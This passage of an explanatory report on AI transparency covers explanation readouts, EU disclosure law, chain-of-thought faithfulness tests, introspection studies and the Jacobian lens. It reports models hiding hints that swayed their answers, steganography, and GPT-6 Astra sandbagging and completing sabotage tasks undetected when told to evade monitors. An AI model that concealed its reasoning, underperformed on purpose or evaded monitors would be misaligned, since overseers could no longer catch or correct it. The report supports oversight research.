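5. Low cost and delay: producing the readout and reading it take less than they save. A method fails if a user could have checked the answer by hand in the same time, or if the readout of an agent's plan arrives after the agent has acted.
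6. Access: the person relying on the answer can get the readout, or someone acting for them can. To test this, an ordinary customer tries to obtain a readout of their own conversation in the product they use.

A method can meet some of these and fail others. The complete list of 160,000 labels for one answer, from the earlier example, might be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. A detector could be well calibrated without being faithful if it picked up a pattern in the activations that usually accompanies errors but doesn't cause them. It would still be useful as a warning, but it could stop working without notice if a new version of the model made the same errors without the pattern.

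The requirements also matter more for some uses than for others. Every use in the table needs coverage and access except the first, which hardly needs a readout.

| Use | Cheapest good check | Most useful readout | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting one's own email | Read the result | None | |
| Looking up a fact | Open a reliable source | A warning that the answer may be wrong | Calibration, low cost |
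| Summarising a long document | Read the document | The passages behind each claim | Faithfulness, comprehensibility |
| Personal health advice | Ask a pharmacist or doctor | A warning, plus the personal details the model took into account | Calibration, faithfulness |
| Giving a task to an agent | Go through every action | A warning before an action that can't be undone | Calibration, low delay |

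In three of the five rows, the user mainly needs a warning. An explanation helps only someone who can judge whether it describes a good way of reaching the answer. A patient who learned that features for "kidney", "ibuprofen" and "safe" had contributed to a reply would still not know whether the reply was correct. But if the readout showed that the model had ignored the kidney disease, the patient could ask again or phone a pharmacist, which takes no medical training. For the tenant, an explanation is more useful than a warning, because one that points to clause 14 cuts the check from an hour spent reading the lease to a minute.

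### A warning that catches four errors in five

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A readout flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10 percent of the right ones. (The figures are hypothetical.)

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Most of the flags are false alarms, since only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, or 30 percent, are wrong. But just 10 of the 865 unflagged answers are wrong, or about 1.2 percent, compared with 5 percent of all answers.

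Whether this should change what a user does depends on what errors and checks cost. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of a check. If a check always finds the error, then it is worth making when

p × L > c.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and a wrong answer wastes an hour. Without the readout, the expected loss per answer is 5 percent of 60 minutes, or three minutes. That is less than a check takes, so a sensible user accepts every answer and loses 50 hours to the 50 errors. With the readout, the expected loss on a flagged answer is almost 18 minutes, so the user checks those and accepts the rest. The 135 checks take 11¼ hours and the ten remaining errors waste ten hours, so the total falls from 50 hours to 21¼. This saves an average of 1 minute and 44 seconds per answer, which is the most time the user could spend reading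 each readout before it stopped being worthwhile. A coloured flag takes far less time than that to read, but a page of features might take more.

The same readout has a different effect if each wrong answer the user acts on wastes four hours. Without the readout, the user would check everything, which takes 83 hours and lets no errors through. With it, they should check only the flagged answers, for a total of about 51 hours, including the time lost to missed errors. This saves about 32 hours, but they now act on ten wrong answers they would otherwise have caught.

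If a mistake would lose the user more than about seven hours, even a 1.2 percent chance of one justifies a five-minute check, so they should check every answer, flagged or not. If it would lose them less than about 17 minutes, even flagged answers aren't worth checking. This readout would therefore help with many questions of moderate importance, but a patient asking about a dangerous combination of medicines should still phone the pharmacist. The readout would have to catch more than 98 percent of errors, with the same number of false alarms, before users could reasonably skip the check when a mistake would lose them 1,000 times as much time as checking takes.

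The error rate among unflagged answers also depends on how often the assistant is wrong to begin with. On obscure subjects, where 200 answers in 1,000 might be wrong, a readout with the same detection rates would miss 40 errors among 760 unflagged answers. A user who trusted the unflagged answers would be wrong about 5.3 percent of the time, slightly worse than the original 5 percent for all subjects. A detector may well do worse on obscure subjects, so its developer would need to publish separate figures for them.

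The calculation assumes that users respond sensibly. Some may start to ignore the flags because seven in ten are false alarms. Others may read unflagged answers less carefully and miss errors they would otherwise have noticed. Measuring the size of these effects requires experiments with real users, so the test of comprehensibility measures people's decisions rather than whether they like the readout.

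### What users, providers and auditors need

The philosopher Carlos Zednik has argued that explanations of opaque systems should be judged by whether they answer the questions that particular people need answered in their roles. On this view, there is no single correct amount of transparency for a model, because people in different roles need different questions answered.

Suppose an assistant sometimes gives adult doses of a medicine when parents ask about children. A parent needs to know, before giving the medicine, that this particular answer might be wrong. To fix the error, the provider needs to know why it happens. Perhaps the model fails to use the child's age when the question is long, or it never learned the children's dose. These faults need different repairs, so the provider needs a faithful explanation. The provider can wait a week for one and employs people who can read a technical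 account.

An auditor, such as a regulator or an independent testing body, has to find out how often the error occurs and whether the provider's claims about its detector are true. This requires many cases and enough access to repeat the provider's measurements. Anyone can repeat them on an open-weight model. Some other models disclose part of their internal states (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., *Tracing the Data Trail*, 2026), but an auditor of a fully closed model needs an agreement with the provider or a law that compels cooperation.

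Users don't always have to see a readout to benefit from it. A provider could run a detector on every answer and, when it flags one, have the assistant consult a reliable source or decline to give a dose. This would spare users the time of reading the readout and most of the difficulty of understanding it. But they would depend on the provider to choose which errors to look for and how many false alarms to tolerate. A provider that loses customers when its assistant refuses too often has a reason to set the threshold for flagging high. Independent audits would therefore matter more.

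### What the law gives users

The most general right to transparency in European law comes from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. It doesn't entitle users to learn how a system arrived at an answer. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which these duties apply. Providers of systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking content, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this delay doesn't extend to systems that interact directly with people.

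Article 86 of the Act comes closer. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. It could apply when an employer screens job applications with a language model. It would not apply when someone asks ChatGPT whether to accept a job offer, because no organisation has made a decision about them.

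The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on that category, so people probably can't make much use of it before then, even if the article formally applies earlier.

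An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified that right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). If the explanation involves trade secrets, a company can be made to give the protected information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

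The judgment's standard resembles two of the six requirements. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", which is close to requiring faithfulness. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. By that reasoning, a recording of 65 million activations wouldn't satisfy the Court either.

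SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that one kind of explanation the Court considered suitable is telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Someone refused a contract might learn that they would have been accepted with one fewer unpaid bill. A company can find this out by altering the input and running the system again, without looking inside it. Neither the GDPR, as the Court reads it, nor Articles 50 and 86 of the AI Act require anyone to read a model's activations.

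## What models say about their own reasoning

Anyone can read an assistant's account of how it reached an answer, while few users will ever see its activations. The account is in ordinary language and appears within seconds, and many assistants already offer some form of it. It therefore starts well on comprehensibility, cost and access, three of the six requirements, but its faithfulness is much less certain.

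### Four kinds of text about an answer

Suppose an assistant answers the Kyoto question with "the yen". A user might see four kinds of text about its reasoning, each with a different connection to the answer.

- A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to cause it: "Kyoto is in Japan, so the currency is the yen."
- A provider's summary, such as "Identified the country and its currency", condenses the chain of thought for the user. It plays no part in producing the answer, and it can omit or distort what the full text contains.
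- An explanation on request comes after the answer. If the user asks "How did you know?", the model writes a suitable reply to the conversation so far. The reply can't have influenced an answer that already existed.
- A report on internal states is about the model's processing, as when a user asks whether it had Japan in mind before it wrote anything.

When asked to explain an answer, a model could draw on what it computed at earlier positions. But its training text is full of people explaining how they know things, and it could write an equally good explanation from those examples alone.

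### Testing with a planted hint

The usual test of a chain of thought plants a known influence and checks whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B."
3. If the model now answers B, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

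If 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those 200 cases, the model acknowledges the influence 30 percent of the time. Some answers would have switched by chance even without the hint, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence.

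Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggesting an answer to a model could change its choice, even though its step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering also sometimes used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. The main experiment had 5,788 trials, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints cited a user's belief, and others imitated a technical tag marking an answer as verified. When Mehta told the models only to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8 percent).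 When Mehta told them to look for hints and report any they found, the figure rose to 100 percent.

The 20.7 percent figure counts every trial, including those in which the hint had no visible effect, so it doesn't show that reasoning text is unfaithful four times out of five. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. Its reasoning may have been an accurate account of how it reached that answer.

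A more relevant rate can be calculated from Mehta's table of outcomes. In 382 trials, a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. All of these were among the 3,819 trials without explicit instructions, because every response in the other trials mentioned the hint, so the rate was 10 percent. This probably overstates the hidden influence, because Mehta counted a hint as followed whenever the model picked the hinted answer, without checking what it would have picked without the hint. Models chose one of the other wrong answers in 18.6 percent of all trials, so they could clearly make mistakes that the hint hadn't suggested.

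The measurement of mentions is also crude. A program searched the responses for terms such as "hint", "verified" and "note that", and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It could count false mentions, since "note that" is common in ordinary reasoning, and miss real ones that used other words. The rates varied too much between models for the average to describe any one of them. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5 percent. Because OpenAI has withheld the full reasoning of some of its models, the GPT-5.2 text may have been an explanation written for the reader rather than its chain of thought.

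Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed any hints. In the default condition, 99.4 percent of the replies were yes, which Mehta takes as proof that the models had seen the hints and deliberately left them out. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it by processing the question again. The follow-up question also suggested there was something to find, as Mehta acknowledges.

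### Why asking for full disclosure doesn't solve the problem

If explicit instructions produce 100 percent acknowledgment, users might simply ask an assistant to list everything that influenced it. Mehta's further experiments give several reasons for caution. With a wider range of hints, acknowledgment under the same instructions fell to between 85 and 90 percent. When the questions contained no hints at all, Mehta still recorded a reported hint in 68.2 percent of 220 trials. (If the program used the same search terms here, it would have counted a reply such as "I see no hints" as a report of one, so the true rate of false reports could be much lower.)

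The instructions also seemed to make the answers worse. Accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 percent, and models chose the hinted wrong answer 53.2 percent of the time, up from 29.5 percent. Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent. The groups didn't answer matched sets of questions, though, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the change.

Hints that appeal to a user's opinion are the most worrying for everyday use, since people often mention their opinions when they ask for advice. In an experiment with seven kinds of hint, models chose the answer attributed to a usually correct user 45.5 percent of the time, a higher rate than for any other kind. They mentioned that hint in 43.6 percent of trials, compared with 71.8 percent for a hint attributed to a textbook.

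A user who suspects an assistant of agreeing with them too readily can run a version of the experiment themselves by asking again in a new conversation, ideally several times, without giving their opinion. If the advice consistently changes, their opinion affected it, even if the model's written reasoning doesn't show this. The user can test only one suspected influence at a time this way, and will miss any they don't think to test.

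### Other ways for reasoning text to mislead

Hint tests check for reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already chosen. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways a chain of thought can fail that a hint won't reveal.

Sometimes a model needs the extra computation that comes with writing out its reasoning, but uses it for a calculation unrelated to the words. To test for this, researchers change or delete part of the written reasoning and let the model continue. If they replace "Kyoto is in Japan" with "Kyoto is in Mexico" and the model still names the yen as Kyoto's currency, the sentence probably didn't affect the answer much.

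A model could also hide information in its exact choice or order of words, a technique known as steganography. Researchers can test for this by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model can still solve the task. If its accuracy drops even though the meaning is the same, the original wording contained information that a reader couldn't see.

Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of these tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some faithfulness results but measure them differently, so their assistants are hard to compare.

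### Explanations that help people predict a model

A model's explanation can be useful even if it isn't a complete record of the computation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations from 18 leading models help predict those models' behaviour, using language models as the predictors. Reading the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. With explanations from the best models, the predictors avoided about a third of the errors they made without them.

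The result was the same for chains of thought as for explanations addressed to the user. This is good evidence that the text contains information about how a model decides. But even for the best models, two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained wrong, and an explanation can lead to a correct prediction without being faithful. If an assistant explains that ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys, a reader can predict its advice to other kidney patients, even if the assistant didn't use that fact to reach its own answer.

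Older work was more pessimistic. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested explanations that could be checked against the model's own behaviour. For example, if a model names the words that decided its answer, researchers can remove those words and see whether the answer changes. The results depended so heavily on the model and the task that the paper advised against trusting such explanations in general. Today's models are much stronger, but the variation is still a problem for users, who can't look up whether explanations are reliable for their particular question.

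Asking for an explanation in the prompt can also change the model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites experiments in which models performed worse when the prompt included this request.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Hint tests may show chains of thought at their least informative. Copying the letter B takes so little computation that a model can do it in a single pass, without writing about it. But if a calculation has more successive steps than the model has layers, the model needs to write down intermediate results, so it can't easily leave them out. Emmons and colleagues make this claim in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

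The argument is strongest for agents with complicated jobs. An agent that had to plan a fraudulent payment over many steps would probably have to write down some of the plan. The argument is weaker for many everyday requests, such as a short factual question or a request for an opinion on a job offer, because a model may be able to answer without writing any reasoning. Even on hard tasks, the argument shows only that the model needs some intermediate text, not that a person can understand it.

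Safety researchers often ask whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect misbehaviour by reading a chain of thought. They call this monitorability, and it is a narrower question than whether the chain of thought is faithful. A chain of thought might omit most of the reasons for a payment but include "the user hasn't approved this", which is all a monitor needs. Another might be entirely accurate but worded so strangely that the monitor misses the important line. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

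Testers measure what the chain of thought adds by comparing monitors that see only an agent's actions with monitors that also see its chain of thought. If both catch the same amount of misbehaviour, the chain of thought isn't helping. Companies also measure whether people can read it. Davies and Bearman propose a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and Google DeepMind already reports results in that form. These measurements are needed because the reasoning can be hard to read. In a report on one incident with its agents, OpenAI added "plain-language interpretations" to the reasoning it quoted.

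### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

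The company adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company also found no evidence of steganography and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the argument about necessary text, but it isn't very reassuring if the range of such tasks is growing. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's system card (the technical safety report for the model) describes the set of tasks Astra can do with no chain of thought as "greatly expanded".

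The decline also appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations, not just in tests that encourage evasion, according to a system card statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline affected most output lengths, so it isn't limited to very short answers.

Other companies report mixed results. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version when given the most effective prompt. A model that can reshape its reasoning won't necessarily do so. Both companies measured their own models, and they used different methods.

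The change in Astra may come from its design. Press reports described it as a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This would let a model take more reasoning steps without writing text, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force it to write out its reasoning. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed the reports. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

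Davies and Bearman recommend giving independent evaluators access to a model's original reasoning and to relevant details of its design. They don't propose the same access for the public, partly because chains of thought can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

### Asking a model about its internal states

A model that could observe its own activations might report steps it hadn't written down. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a method called concept injection to test whether Claude models had this ability. He told a model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on only some trials. On those trials, he added a vector representing a concept to the model's activations. He then asked the model what it detected.

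The models reported an injection on some of the trials that had one and on very few that didn't. Both rates matter, because a model that always reported an injection would never miss one. Nothing in the prompt showed which trials had an injection, so the models must have been responding to a change in their activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this much in *Can LLMs Introspect?* but offer a simpler explanation than self-observation. An injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that responds to anything unusual would pass Lindsey's test without being able to tell that someone had altered its activations.

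To separate the explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt was strange. They injected nothing, but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Lindsey's version of Claude isn't available outside Anthropic, so they used open-weight models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced his pattern when the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", but both often classified the strange prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

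Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict their own activations. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but a simple classifier did as well or better using only the words' starting vectors, before any processing by the model. The labels were largely predictable from the sentences, so the model could have succeeded without reading its own activations.

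They conclude only that the evidence neither establishes introspection nor rules it out. They also set a demanding standard for introspection, which requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, not just report them accurately. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds some threshold would often be right but wouldn't meet this standard. Users could manage without introspection in this strong sense if the reports were accurate. The more basic problem for them is that a model that can't distinguish an odd prompt from an altered activation is an unreliable source on what happened inside it.

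### Training models to explain themselves

Models might need training to report accurately on their own reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing interpretability tools to explain Llama 3.1 8B, then trained copies of the model to reproduce those explanations. In the main experiment, each explanation described the kind of text that activates a feature. The researchers inserted the feature's direction into a copy as though it were a token, and trained the copy to write the description.

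The copies were tested on features left out of the training data. Another language model scored how closely each new description matched the existing one, from 0 to 100. The trained copy scored 76.2. An untrained copy scored 40.1 even with the best of five attempts, and reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. So the training taught the model to describe features better than it could when merely asked.

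Li and colleagues also trained other models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after extra training to translate between the two models' activations. They conclude that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Closely related models, such as Llama 3 8B, did just as well as the copy of Llama 3.1 8B, so the advantage seems to come from similar activations rather than from anything like self-awareness.

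In another task, Li and colleagues remove part of a prompt, such as a hint, and record whether the answer changes. They then train a copy of the model to predict this from the full prompt. This task is closer to what users need, because a reliable version could show them what had affected an answer without running the question twice. The researchers report an advantage for self-explanation here too. But training changes the copy, so strictly speaking one model is explaining another. The copy also learns from the output of other tools and can learn their mistakes.

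### What visible reasoning does to trust

People can misjudge an assistant even if its reasoning is completely faithful, so it also matters how they use what they read. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each participant judged a candidate, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision, earning a small payment if it was correct. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which was the most important of the three factors in the correct decision. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

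In this second half, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for those who saw a short piece of reasoning and 81.7 percent for those who saw a longer one. This higher agreement led to worse decisions. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one. The effects are small and come from an artificial task, but they are the opposite of what is needed from a tool meant to help people decide when to overrule an assistant.

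The reasoning in that experiment was usually sensible but lacked one fact. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested what happens when the reasoning contains an error. Each of 800 participants read one AI judgment about a moral situation and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to omit a crucial step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning they had read contained an error.

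Participants flagged 69.0 percent of the contradictions and 66.3 percent of the inventions, but only 39.4 percent of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the sound reasoning, so some of their correct flags were probably guesses. These rates may be higher than in everyday use, where nobody asks readers to look for a mistake. Omissions were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models. An unacknowledged hint is even harder to spot, because the remaining steps can make sense without it.

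People's trust in the AI depended more on its verdict than on its reasoning. Those who agreed with its judgment tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.82), and those who trusted it were less likely to report an error. These associations don't show which came first, since finding an error could also make someone disagree. The evidence on tone is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. Confident wording made people less likely to flag an error, roughly equivalent to a drop from 50 to 38 percent, but didn't change their trust or agreement.

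*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites a study which found that unfaithful explanations can increase trust too. The paper also describes a more promising approach, in which people can edit a diagram of the reasoning instead of just reading it. This made users more aware of the assumptions behind an answer, though they still have to check whether those assumptions are true.

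## Reading an activation as a list of words

The answer "the yen" alone doesn't show whether the model used Japan as an intermediate step, but the model's activations might. The simplest way to check is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. (Logits are the scores a model gives to tokens.) Researchers take the residual stream partway through the model, skip the remaining layers and multiply it by the output table, which the model normally uses after the last layer. Then they look at the words with the highest scores.

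The logit lens relies on a word having the same direction at every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model, where few layers remain, but not earlier. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. An early layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), but the row for "spider" in the output table is (0, 1). Later layers respond to the (1, 0) by adding (0, 1), so the final vector is (1, 1) and the model can output "spider". At the early layer, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 and misses the word.

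Real models show the same pattern. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was Mars. The lens produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers less than about 58 percent of the way through the model.

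### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published a correction in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of the words it disposes the model to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which output number i changes per unit of a tiny change in input number j. In the two-number example, the first number passes through unchanged and also adds to the second, so the table is

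J = (1 0 ; 1 1), with the semicolon separating the rows.

Multiplying the early activation (1, 0) by J gives (1, 1). The output table now gives "spider" a score of 1 instead of 0.

For a real model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the text models are trained on.
2. For layer ℓ and position t, calculate how the final residual stream, at position t and at every later position t′, would respond to a small change in the activation. The software does this by working backwards through the layers, as it does during training.
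3. Average the resulting tables over all positions and texts: Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.
4. To read a new activation hℓ, compute lens(hℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jℓ hℓ)) and sort the results.

In the last formula, Jℓ hℓ estimates what the activation would contribute to the final residual stream in an average context. The function norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W_U is its output table, with one row per token. Softmax turns the resulting scores into shares. If Jℓ is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

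The first three steps are needed only once per model, and each readout after that takes little compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, Jℓ would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, and the output table has another 524 million. One readout would therefore take about 541 million multiplications, roughly 7 percent of what the model needs to process a token.

### Why the lens uses an average

Slightly strengthening the "spider" direction might make "8" more likely in a question about legs, "web" in a fairy tale, and "scream" in a horror story. The texts are more likely to share another effect, which is a higher chance that the model uses the word "spider" itself at some point. Averaging across texts weakens the effects peculiar to one text and keeps the shared one, so it separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effects in a particular context.

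Later positions matter because the model may not use the word immediately. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out that versions of the lens score just slightly better than the logit lens if they include only the current position. His comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses to the research that Anthropic invited from outside experts.

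The lens also gives each word a direction. If u is the word's row in the output table, its direction at layer ℓ is v = Jℓᵀu, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, a small change along v raises the word's score, averaged over contexts, more than any other change of the same size. Researchers can therefore use v to change an activation as well as to read it.

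The tuned lens instead trains a table for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens does, but this makes it worse at showing the steps that led to it. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from 38 percent of the way up the layers, which displaced "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known unstated steps, and the J-lens found those steps most reliably in every set.

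### Swapping a spider for an ant

In the best-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The model might still have got from webs to eight without using "spider". To find out, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant". They calculated how much of each direction the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. If an activation had 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it would afterwards have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". In symbols,

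h(new) = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V holds the two directions, c the two amounts, and σ swaps them. After this change at every token position, the model's answer was "6".

They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 percent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

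Swaps of the intermediate step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the step before it has computed the answer. This timing also helps address the concern that the "ant" direction might contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly and reveal nothing about an intermediate step. If that were happening, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should start to work at the same depth.

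The lists can also show the intermediate results of a longer calculation in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 at a higher layer, and 49 only in the final layers.

One direction can serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But in a broader test of countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures occurred when the original word was weak in the activation. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or the directions for their names don't match the ones it uses.

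### The J-space

Llama has about 31 times as many tokens as its activations have dimensions. With so many word directions, almost any activation could be written as a mixture of them in countless ways, so a mixture would reveal very little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of all activations that can be written exactly under these restrictions. For any other activation, the J-space component is the closest activation in that set, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

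The remainder is much larger than the J-space component, which accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations after subtracting what random directions would explain. But the J-space component influences reasoning far more than its size suggests. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers estimated the direction of the unstated step without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same step. They then split this direction into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the direction, but swapping that component alone changed the answer in 61 percent of trials.

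Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of cases. Even this effect seems to come mostly through the J-space, because later layers can use the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts fixed, the swap changed the answer in only 6 percent of cases.

About 25 word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, but the model may be handling fewer than 25 separate ideas. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that several of the words can describe one object or scene. An experiment with lists of words supports this. When Claude read unrelated words, about six of those it had read were in the readout at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. After a few animal names, however, the readout filled with animals, including some that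 hadn't yet appeared in the list, so finding "whale" in the readout doesn't show that the text had mentioned a whale.

### What a model can do without it

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it. At every token, across a range of layers, they found the ten most active word directions and removed them from the activation. They kept any word that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just block its next word. They compared the results with those of the unmodified Haiku 4.5.

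- Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text, finding the odd one out, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and extracting answers from a passage.
- It fell well below Haiku 4.5 at multi-step reasoning, summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets.

The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on the two-step prompts to almost zero. Suppression affected school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results. So the lens is probably most useful when an assistant answers without writing out its reasoning.

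The comparison between tasks isn't entirely fair. Most of the tasks on which performance held up involve choosing from a few options or copying from a passage, while most of those on which it fell require the model to produce its own answer. The difference may arise because damage impairs writing more than choosing.

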